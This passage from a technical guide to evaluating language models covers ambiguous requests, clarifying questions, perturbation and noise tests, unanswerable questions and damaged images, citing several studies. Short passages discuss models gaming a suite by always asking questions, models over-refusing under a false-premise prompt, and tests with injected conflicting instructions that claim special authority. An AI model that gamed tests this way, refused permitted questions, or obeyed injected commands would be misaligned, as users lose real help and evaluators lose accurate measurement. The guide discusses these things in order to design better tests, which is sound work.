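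Allocation by expected loss gives each slice a share of tests proportional to P(k) · r(k) · c(k), its contribution to the total harm. This puts the most effort where improvements would help users most. The table treats every failure as equally harmful. If a failure involving a rare API did four times as much harm as any other, that slice would get 541 tests instead of 204. However, the team needs to know the failure rates before it has measured them. A slice that the team wrongly believes to be safe gets few tests, which makes the mistake harder to discover.

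An equal split needs no such estimates and is good for comparing slices. But it depends on where the team draws the boundaries, because splitting one slice in two doubles its share of the tests relative to the others. A sensible compromise is to divide the first 400 tests equally among the slices, use the results to estimate failure rates, and allocate the other 800 by expected loss, with a minimum for every slice.

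### Real, edited and synthetic inputs

Real requests are the best evidence of how users write, but they often contain personal data. A support message may include a name and the details of a dispute, and a screenshot may show a private email in another window. Removing the name is not always enough, because a job title and a date can also identify someone. Before copying requests into the suite, the team should check that its privacy terms allow this use and limit who can see the originals. It should then replace personal details with invented ones in the same format. For example, an eight-digit account number should stay eight digits, because a blank or a placeholder may change the model's answer. The suite may outlive the logs, so the team also needs a way to find and remove a customer's requests if it has to delete that customer's data. The same precautions apply to replaying production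 conversations with a new model.

Edited inputs suit slices such as degraded screenshots. A tester can make a twin by covering part of a clean image, as long as the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Synthetic inputs can fill empty cells in the coverage table or test a feature that has no users yet. When a real request is too sensitive to keep, the team can record what made it difficult and write a synthetic one. Li and colleagues kept their generated tests close to real text by choosing ten varied reviews from each cluster and having a language model write short tests based on them. They penalised similarity when choosing the reviews, because otherwise the selection included near-copies such as "Great album".

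Synthetic requests may still be tidier than those that users send. To check, the team can mix them with real requests and ask support staff to pick out the synthetic ones. If the staff can do so easily, the generator needs better examples. The team should also record the origin of every test and compare the pass rates of synthetic and real tests within each slice. If a model passes 95% of the synthetic tests for ambiguous requests but only 80% of the real ones, the synthetic tests are probably too easy.

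## Testing ambiguous and underspecified requests

In the traffic example, ambiguous requests caused more failures than any other slice. A slice with that name usually combines three different problems.

A request is ambiguous if its wording has more than one distinct reading. "Send me the report on the server" may mean a report about the server or one stored there. A request is underspecified if its meaning is clear but it leaves out a detail the model needs. For example, "Export my invoices for the audit" omits the year the audit covers. A request is vague if it depends on a word with no sharp boundary. "Delete the old backups" is vague because no particular age makes a backup old.

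These differences affect what a tester can write down in advance. The same kind of test works for ambiguous requests and for underspecified ones whose missing detail has only a few likely values, because both have a short list of readings. A vague request, such as "delete the old backups", has clear cases and borderline ones. A test can require the model to delete a backup from 2019 and keep yesterday's, but it shouldn't penalise either choice for a backup that is six months old.

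### A working taxonomy

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous trivia questions by what is unclear: the time, the place, the scope, the wording, which of several people or things with the same name the user means, or which version of a work. A product team can merge the last two into one "reference" category, but it also needs categories for output format and for constraints that users leave out of coding tasks.

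| What is unclear | Request | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Reset Jordan's password" | Either of two users called Jordan |
| Time | "How many tickets did we close last quarter?" | Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter |
| Place | "How much tax do I add to this invoice?" | The seller's country or the buyer's |
| Scope | "Turn off notifications" | For this project or the whole account |
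| Format | "Give me the customer list" | A spreadsheet or text in the chat |
| Unstated constraint | "Write a script that removes duplicate customers" | May change the live database, or only a copy |

Su and Cardie compared the models' explanations of why questions were ambiguous with explanations from people. Almost all the models cited shared names too often and scope too rarely, so a team that has a model draft its ambiguous requests may get too few with ambiguous scope. Requests that have no correct answer under any reading need separate tests.

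### How common underspecified questions are

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates how many questions in four popular test sets are underspecified, a term that here includes ambiguous and vague questions. A language model classified 3,824 questions without seeing any accompanying text. It flagged 15.9% of those in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts.

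The TriviaQA figure is the less reliable of the two. The classifier was right on 77% of 150 questions that an expert had checked. If it made mistakes equally often on clear and underspecified questions, it would flag 23% of a set that contained only clear ones. It flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, so its false positive rate there must be lower, but false positives could still account for much of that figure. Some of the flagged questions also seem to have only one reading. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a composer's father. The classifier flagged it because the cause of death is disputed, which is uncertainty about the facts rather than about what the user means.

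The researchers then had models rewrite the flagged questions to fill the gaps. GPT-4o's score on flagged questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Across the three sets other than TriviaQA, the two models tested gained between 9 and 20 percentage points. The rewriting models could see the correct answers and may have added hints, so the researchers treat these gains as an upper bound.

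None of these percentages describes a product's traffic. When a team labels its own requests, the labellers should see everything the model receives, because the earlier conversation or the customer's account often supplies a detail missing from the message.

### Writing the tests

The easiest way to write an ambiguous request is to start with a complete one whose correct answer is already known, then remove or blur a single detail. *ClarEval* (2026) prompts a language model to do this to short programming tasks by omitting information, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The detail must also be absent from everything else the tested model can see. For *AM-Bench*, a set of tasks for software agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had their drafting model compare tool names, tool descriptions and error messages as well as the requests, since any of these can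 reveal the detail.

The tester then lists the readings that a reasonable user might intend. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several clarified versions of a question and groups those with the same meaning. It keeps two readings separate even if both lead to the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer to a follow-up question could depend on the measure. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) instead merges readings that share an answer. Merging suits a test with a single reply, because the user gets the right answer either way. A test of a longer conversation should keep the readings separate.

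Next, several people who know the product rate the readings independently. Each divides 100 points among the readings according to how likely a user is to mean each one. The average for the most likely reading, divided by 100, estimates its probability, q. Logs can improve the estimate if later messages show what users meant. Automatic methods cannot yet replace raters. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, the best method that Nahum and colleagues tested would identify the ambiguous one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

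The team should keep every rater's scores, because raters who see an ambiguity and raters who miss it can produce the same average. Suppose ten people each divide 100 points between two readings of "last quarter", the calendar quarter and the fiscal quarter. If each gives 70 points to the calendar quarter and 30 to the fiscal quarter, they all see the ambiguity. If seven give all their points to the calendar quarter and three give all theirs to the fiscal quarter, the averages are the same, but nobody has noticed a second reading. Users who write such a request probably won't notice the ambiguity either, so they are unlikely to clarify it unless the model asks.

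Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because they have different ideas of how much doubt makes a request ambiguous. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle mostly avoided AmbigQA, an influential 2020 collection of ambiguous search questions, because its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds, and used newer sets such as CLAMBER (2024) instead. If each rater adds a short reason, the team can correct mistakes and leave genuine disagreement in the data. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) settled disagreements about the type of each chat message by discussion and majority vote. That is reasonable for classifying messages, but here it would discard the information needed to estimate q.

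For each reading, the tester writes a clarified twin, the same request with the missing detail added. Tang and colleagues require a clarified question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway if the question specifies the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson if it specifies the 2016 film. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has only one answer, but that answer is not valid for the original question.

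Twins also help to explain failures. If a model names Johansson without asking for clarification and then gets the 1967 twin wrong, it may not have learned that there was a second answer. Training it to ask more questions might not help with this request.

Clarified versions of ambiguous requests are usually longer than the originals, so a model could score well by asking a clarifying question whenever a request is short. The suite should therefore include short clear requests and long ambiguous ones. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with pairs such as "Generate a poem about the moon" and "Generate anything that is not a poem about the moon", where the longer request allows more possible outputs. Neither request needs a clarifying question, because any output that fits the description will do. A test should expect a question only when some plausible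 answers would be wrong for the user.

### When a model should ask

A model can respond well to an ambiguous request by asking a clarifying question, answering the most likely reading and stating the assumption, or covering several readings. Before seeing any model's output, the team has to decide which of these responses each test will accept.

The choice depends on the probability q of the likeliest reading, the cost L of a wrong guess, and the cost c of a question that resolves the ambiguity. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − q, so guessing costs (1 − q)L on average. The model should ask when

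(1 − q)L > c.

Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of L = 10, asking for clarification has a loss of c = 1, and the model's guess is right with probability q. At q = 0.7, the expected loss from guessing is 3, so the model should ask. At q = 0.95, it is 0.5, so the model should answer. The expected losses from guessing and asking are equal at q = 1 − c/L, which is 0.9 here. If a wrong guess would destroy a customer's data and L is 1,000, the model should ask unless q is above 0.999.

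Stating the assumption makes a wrong guess less harmful, because the user can spot and correct it. If that reduces L from 10 to 3, guessing at q = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.9, and answering becomes slightly better than asking. Covering several readings works best when there are few of them and the answers are short, as in "412 tickets in the calendar quarter, 388 in the fiscal quarter".

The rule assumes that the question resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability s, and the model must otherwise guess, asking is worthwhile when s(1 − q)L > c. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a simulated user wants a company's operating loss carryforward from a table covering two years. When a model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeated the request, and the model answered wrongly. When a model asked "Which period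 are you asking about?", the user gave the year, and the model answered correctly. A test should therefore accept a question only if it asks for the detail that distinguishes the possible readings.

The rule also gives every wrong guess the same penalty. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to "clear" a project, and there is a 0.7 probability that they want its files deleted and a 0.3 probability that they want them archived. The penalty is 100 for deleting files the customer wanted archived, 1 for archiving files they wanted deleted, and 1 for asking a question. The expected penalty is then 30 for deleting, 0.7 for archiving and 1 for asking. The best response is to archive the files and tell the customer, even though the customer probably wanted them deleted.

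Estimates of q are often too rough to settle close cases. If nine of ten raters choose the same reading, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 60% to 98%. If the break-even point is 90%, either asking or answering could be right, so the test should accept both.

### Why the suite needs clear requests

If every test in the suite is ambiguous and the expected response is a question, a model that always asks gets a perfect score. Including a clear version of each request exposes this behaviour, because a question about a complete request only wastes the user's time.

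Li, Wu and Meng tested clarifying questions on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, about 16% of which are ambiguous. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the gold answer. When they instructed a model to ask for clarification first, it did so on every question, ambiguous or clear, and scored 0.177. The same model scored 0.312 when it answered directly. After training with their method, CIGAsk, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones, and scored 0.795.

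Asking for clarification on 26.0% of clear questions may still be too much. PACIFIC has about five clear questions for every ambiguous one, so about 61% of this model's requests for clarification were unnecessary. With the same training, a different base model asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and 3.1% of the clear ones, which would reduce the share of unnecessary requests to about 17%.

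A suite should report how often a model asks for clarification on ambiguous questions and how often it does so on clear ones. The difference between the two rates is a useful summary. It is zero for a model that always asks and for one that never does, and it can be negative. When Li, Wu and Meng let an untrained model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones.

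Results on clear questions also weaken the main claim of *Knowing but Not Showing*, which is that models recognise ambiguity but rarely act on it. Su and Cardie gave ten older models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged more than half of the ambiguous ones, but the models also flagged many clear ones. GPT-4o flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and 65.4% of their clarified versions, so much of its apparent recognition was a tendency to call any question ambiguous. When the researchers simply put the questions to the models, they rarely asked for clarification. The model that asked most often, a version of Claude Haiku, did so on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones.

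Most of the models asked for clarification even less often when Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions, so a team whose product retrieves documents should run its ambiguity tests with retrieval switched on.

Overall accuracy can hide the opposite problem, a model that almost never asks questions. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a test set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Some call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question and some for neither. Seven models, the newest from early 2025, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and only 2% of those that needed one.

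The RIFTS labels are debatable because they depend on how users continued their conversations after replies from older models, and on a program that tried to predict this from the opening message. According to the labels, "What causes tailbone pain?" needs a clarifying question, but an assistant could give a useful answer straight away. The clear messages are also about different subjects from the ambiguous ones, so a difference between the two rates could come from the subject rather than the ambiguity. Comparing each ambiguous message with a clarified version of it would rule this out.

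### Simulated users

If a model asks a good clarifying question, the test has to supply a reply before it can score the final answer. Having people write the replies is slow, so many benchmarks use a second language model as a simulated user. The tester gives the simulated user the original request and one intended reading, which it uses to answer the tested model's questions. The final answer is correct if it matches the gold answer for that reading.

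A simulated user leaks information when it reveals more than the question called for. If the tested model asks "Can you tell me more?" and the simulated user replies with the year, the product and the currency, the vague question looks as good as a precise one. A reply that contains the answer itself is a worse leak. To prevent both, Li, Wu and Meng told their simulated user to give no figures, supply only the detail requested, push back against vague questions and stay under 20 words.

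The simulated user may volunteer details even when instructed not to, so the team should test it too. One check is to replace each of the tested model's questions with "Can you tell me more?" If the final answers are much better than answers given without any question, the simulated user is probably volunteering details. A stricter solution is to write a fixed reply for each missing detail and use a model only to match questions to replies. The model can still choose the wrong reply, but it can't add details to it.

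A simulated user can also contradict its assigned interpretation of the request. Li, Wu and Meng checked eight conversations for each of two small models playing the user. The larger model's replies fitted the assigned interpretation in all eight, while the smaller model's replies did so in only one. In one case the user was supposed to mean the first two quarters, but the smaller model replied "Fiscal Year 2019". An error like this makes a good clarifying question look useless. Even an accurate simulated user may be too cooperative, since real users sometimes don't know the answer or don't reply.

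### Missing details in agent tasks

Gaps in a request matter more when the model acts on it. AM-Bench adapts 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or compiling a sales report, and gives each one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues tested five models from 2026, each with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and runs its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed its constraints.

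| Version | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if the user had replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

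The agents finish the task about as often when constraints are missing as when the instructions are complete, so a suite that checked only the final result would record no problem. However, the 0% success rate is not entirely the agents' fault, because the evaluators enforced rules that the request no longer mentioned. A careful person might have avoided obviously confidential files, but could not have followed an arbitrary rule without asking. A team should therefore test only those unstated constraints that a competent colleague would assume or ask about.

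Agents that asked a question in AM-Bench got no reply. To estimate what a reply would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same system on the complete version of the task. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is the run's actual success and F is that average, the estimated success is

(1 − C)J + C·F.

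This needs no simulated user, but it treats even a vague question as if the user had replied with the complete instructions, just as a simulated user that leaks everything would. The estimates are therefore probably too high. Even so, estimated success with missing constraints rose only to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about them.

Results on complete tasks also didn't predict which model would do best on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions. Giving credit for questions didn't change the order of the models. The harness also had a large effect on how often agents asked questions. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. A team should therefore run these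 tests in the harness its customers will use.

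## Testing rewordings, noise, distractors and unanswerable questions

A model should notice when a request can be read in several ways, but it should ignore most other differences in how people write. A customer who types carelessly or mentions an irrelevant detail wants the same answer as one who writes carefully. To test this, a team can take a problem with a known answer, make different kinds of edits to it, from light to heavy, and measure how much editing it takes before the model's accuracy drops.

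### One problem, four tests

School arithmetic is convenient for a demonstration because each answer is a single number.

| Version | Problem | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pens. She gives 9 of the pens to her class. How many of the pens are left? | Answer 39 |
| Paraphrase | Maria picked up 4 packs of pens, 12 to a pack, and handed out 9 pens to her class. How many of those pens does she still have? | Answer 39 |
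| Typing error | Maria buys 4 boxse of 12 pens. (The rest is unchanged.) | Answer 39 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, with "Her sister has 5 pencils." before the question | Answer 39 |
| Impossible premise | The original, but she gives away 60 of the pens | Point out that she has only 48 pens |

The paraphrase, the typing error and the irrelevant sentence are invariance tests, and a careless edit can ruin any of them by changing the correct answer or making it ambiguous. "Maria buys 12 pens in 4 boxes" keeps both numbers and nearly all the words, but changes the answer to 3 pens. Zheng and Saparov exempted numerals from their typos, which protects "9" but not "nine", and a single typo can turn "nine" into "none". "Three of the pens are dry" would be a poor distractor because some people would leave dry pens out of the count. A model fails the impossible version if it answers −12 without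 comment.

### Requested and measured severity

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built such tests from 100 school problems. Six families of edits preserve the answer: paraphrases, spelling noise, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with unneeded detail, and instructions that conflict with the task. A seventh family makes the question unanswerable. Each family has five levels. A language model wrote 5,673 candidate tests, and 4,473 passed automatic checks of their numbers and meaning.

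A generator asked for a heavy paraphrase may return a light one. If the team files that test under the level it requested, the results for heavy paraphrases will include easy tests and the model will look more robust than it is. Golsefid instead measured each test after generation and filed it under the level it had actually reached. For five families, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

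m = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and edited texts. The levels for conflicting instructions depend on how forceful the wording is, and those for unanswerable questions are five different types of problem.

Filing tests by measured severity is good practice, but character similarity is a poor measure of difficulty. In the pens problem, changing 9 to 60 makes the question impossible but has a magnitude of only 0.015, compared with 0.01 for the typing error and 0.12 for the sentence about the sister. A separate scale for each family is easier to interpret, such as the percentage of words with a typo or the number of irrelevant sentences. For paraphrases, *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, can translate a text into another language and back. A more distant language changes the wording more. The team can check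 its scale by having people solve a sample from each level.

### Stability and the collapse point

Golsefid summarised each family with two figures. Stability is accuracy weighted by magnitude:

Stability = Σ mᵢ·sᵢ / Σ mᵢ, summed over all tests,

where sᵢ is 1 if the model gets test i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. (Unanswerable questions can earn partial credit.) The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unedited problems.

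Suppose a model solves 90% of the unedited problems, so its threshold is 72%, and each level has the same number of tests.

| Level | Magnitude | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |

The collapse point is level 4. Stability (71.7%) is lower than average accuracy (76.8%) because the model fails most often on the tests with the largest changes.

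Using each model's own baseline lets us compare strong and weak models, but it is lenient towards strong ones. A model that starts at 98% has a threshold of 78.4%, so its error rate can rise from 2% to more than 21% before it "collapses". For a model that starts at 72%, the error rate only has to rise from 28% to about 42%. A team whose product rarely fails would want a warning much earlier, for example when the error rate doubles.

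Chance also affects the collapse point. The study has about 128 tests for each combination of family and level, so a model whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring below a threshold of 78.4%. A team should therefore look at the whole curve as well as the level at which it crosses the threshold.

### Which edits hurt which models

Golsefid tested four models, from the reasoning model o4-mini to phi4-mini, a small model that runs locally. The table shows their stability in each family, with any collapse point in brackets. The first row shows accuracy on the unedited problems.

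| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Spelling noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (1) | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (5) | 0.74 (5) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (4) |
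| Unanswerable | 0.70 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.77 (5) |

Every model fell below its threshold on conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions, but none did on paraphrases or formatting changes. Only phi4-mini had serious trouble with spelling noise, and only GPT-4o mini had serious trouble with irrelevant sentences and padding. An overall score would hide these differences, since GPT-4o mini beats phi4-mini on the unedited problems but does worse with extra text. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because GPT-4o mini was told to reply with only the answer in a fixed format, while phi4-mini was told to write a step-by-step solution first.

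The tests of conflicting instructions always count the original answer as correct, whether the added text is a mild suggestion, a command that claims special authority, or something in between. The results depend on this rule, which is debatable. If a customer ends a question about a price with "ignore the discount", the model should usually ignore it. Before writing such tests, a team has to decide whose instructions take priority in its product.

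All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Grade-school mathematics is also a narrow basis for conclusions about other work. A support question, for example, may have several acceptable answers, and its important details are seldom as easy to identify as the numbers in a sum.

### Questions with no answer

Golsefid used five types of unanswerable questions. The models recognised 92% to 95% of those with missing information and 78% to 90% of those that cited fabricated evidence. They did worse on values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). Three models recognised only 7% or 8% of the problems with impossible premises and mostly did the arithmetic anyway on the rest. The weakest model, phi4-mini, recognised 47%.

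These five types are numbered as levels 1 to 5, although the numbers don't form a scale. A low score at level 3 in this family only means that a model did badly on values nobody can know yet. The impossible premises also account for much of the drop when Golsefid combines all families by level, where o4-mini falls from 98% on unedited problems to 65% at level 5.

The low scores on impossible premises are surprising because the prompt told the models not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise or an impossible scenario. Either the models ignored this instruction more than 90% of the time, or some questions were less impossible than intended. Language models checked the questions, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies, including its own. Golsefid did not check a sample against human judgements, so someone should read the questions before treating this as a general weakness.

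The design also doesn't show whether a model refuses too often. Only the unanswerable questions came with the instruction to watch for false premises, so a model that rejected every question under that prompt would have scored perfectly. This might be why phi4-mini did best. Each unanswerable question needs an answerable version with the same prompt, just as each ambiguous request needs a clear version. In the pens problem, for example, Maria could give away 40 pens instead of 60.

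### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Golsefid's 100 problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier and much-discussed set of tests by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics, into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names. In a further set, the researchers added a detail that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and models subtracted five of the kiwis because they were described as "a bit smaller than average". Accuracy fell by up to 65% on this set, and the researchers concluded that the models were imitating familiar solutions rather than reasoning.

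The evidence for a general drop on the new versions is weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for versions of the same problem being related, and found a significant change in 8.

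Both reanalyses also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight cases. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer predicted more mistakes. So for at least some models, the new versions tested arithmetic as well as reasoning. A team that changes the numbers in a problem should keep them in the original range unless it wants to test larger ones.

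The effect of irrelevant details was much stronger, and ICLR Blogposts found it significant for every model. But those details may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original distractors were never released, Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and the models' accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 new distractors as irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the rejected distractors was that some of a basketball player's three-point shots had later been confirmed as two-pointers, which would reasonably change his total.

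This rerun makes it hard to argue that current models fail on any stray detail, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A language model chose which distractors were irrelevant, so it may have kept those that language models easily ignore. A second model kept 36% of the distractors, compared with the first model's 12%, and the drops were still insignificant. Having people solve the edited problems would be a better check. The added sentence is a fair distractor if they all ignore it, but if they disagree about it, the problem belongs with the ambiguous requests.

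### Noise and rewording in newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy when the text contains errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edited questions from six multiple-choice test sets. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5% on average under the most harmful word-level edit, such as typos or split words, but only 0.4% under the most harmful paraphrase. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost 9.3% under the word-level edit and 5.7% under the paraphrase. Taking the worst edit in each group exaggerates the losses somewhat. The paraphrases may also have been too easy, because GPT-4o wrote them and could have tidied up the questions.

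*When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) grades edits on five levels, from character errors at level 1, through changes of word, syntax and phrasing, to rambling at level 5. Typos and similar errors harmed Opus 4.5's performance far more than paraphrases did, so the levels are not in order of difficulty. A graded test should increase one kind of edit at a time.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right and p is the average over all questions, the part due to wording is

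average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by p(1 − p).

Suppose a model always gets two questions right, always gets a third wrong, and gets a fourth right in half of its versions. The variance between versions of the same question averages 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.234, so wording accounts for 27% of the variation. In the paper's tests, this share reached about half for some models. Those tests ran each version only once, so the share also includes random differences between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

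Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to protect against typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words in four sets of questions. When they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. They tested no other model both ways, so the larger loss with reasoning may be peculiar to GPT-5.4. In smaller models, adding "um" or "you know" had little effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between typos and fillers to how models split text. They argue that a misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, which draw the model's attention away from the relevant evidence, while a filler leaves the other words intact.

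These losses are hard to reconcile with o4-mini's near-perfect score on Golsefid's noisy problems. The difference may arise partly because Golsefid rejected problems whose numbers had changed, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that failures on school arithmetic mainly involved numbers. If noise turns 12 into 13, a model that calculates with 13 has made no mistake. But the other three sets involve reading and common sense, so changed numbers probably don't explain the whole loss.

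### Other languages, dialects and scripts

Nearly all of these results are for English. Zhu and colleagues include one set of mathematics problems in Chinese, on which keyboard noise lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. It is unclear whether real users' typing errors would have a similar effect. People usually type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing a character, so a typical error is choosing a wrong character with the same sound rather than hitting a neighbouring key.

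Character similarity doesn't work as a severity scale across languages. A faithful Hindi translation shares almost no characters with the English original, so its magnitude is close to 1, although the problem is no harder for a Hindi speaker. For customers who mix languages, a better ladder would replace one English noun with a Hindi word, then translate half the sentence, then all of it. A separate pair of twins can compare Hindi in Latin letters with Hindi in its own script, so the team can tell whether the language or the script caused a failure.

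Speakers of the language or dialect should write these tests, and other speakers should solve them before the model does. In several English dialects, "She didn't give them none of the pens" means that she gave them no pens. An automatic rewrite into standard English could turn this into "She gave them some of the pens", which changes the answer. Numbers can also be misread, since "1.200" means 1,200 in German and 1.2 in English.

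## Testing occluded, degraded and unfamiliar images

Damage to an image can remove the detail a question is about, whereas a typing error usually leaves a sentence readable. Test writers therefore have to check that people can still answer from the edited image and, if they can't, decide what the model should do instead. A team can make difficult images by damaging or partly covering clean ones, or collect kinds of images that its customers rarely send.

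### Damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern for tests with damaged images in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to photographs at graded severities, then measured how many mistakes image classifiers made. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) extended the approach to vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench*, using 49 perturbations. They applied 42 of these at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at only one, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the images, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level problems in subjects from science to the humanities. The averages below cover the nine models that answered without reasoning first.

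Making the picture very dark lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. The darkening figure may be too low, since a separate breakdown gives 4.0 points for the Qwen family, but that is still about half the loss from glass blur. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for InternVL3.5, another of the four model families.

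| Damage | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Enlargement | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe the damage looks is a poor guide to difficulty, but part of the mismatch comes from their scales. They set the three levels separately for each kind of damage, so "mild" glass blur can't be compared directly with "strong" darkening. Glass blur even did less harm at higher settings. The setting controls how widely the filter smears the picture, but glass blur also scrambles neighbouring pixels, and heavier smearing may hide the scrambling.

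They also found that in 30% of the combinations of model and damage type on MMBench, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro, at least one stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one. But if a type of damage had no effect, chance alone would put its three scores out of order about five times in six. Many of these cases may therefore involve damage that barely affected the models' scores.

Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points when software enlarged the image sixfold. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such edits disturb the small patches that the models divide an image into, but they didn't test this. Enlarging a picture shouldn't remove detail, so a team that sees such a loss should first check whether its software crops or shrinks large images before the model receives them.

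Some edits also change the correct answer. Turning images upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, mirroring them by 6.9, and inverting their colours by 10.1, but the researchers scored every setting against the original answers. Mirroring a picture reverses the answer to which of two cups is on the left, and inverting the colours turns a red car cyan. Accuracy fell most on MMBench questions about image style and comparing attributes, where an edit can easily change what is true. Some of the measured loss may therefore be correct answers marked as wrong. A team should write a new gold answer for such a test or leave it out.

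### Comparing the loss with the value of the image

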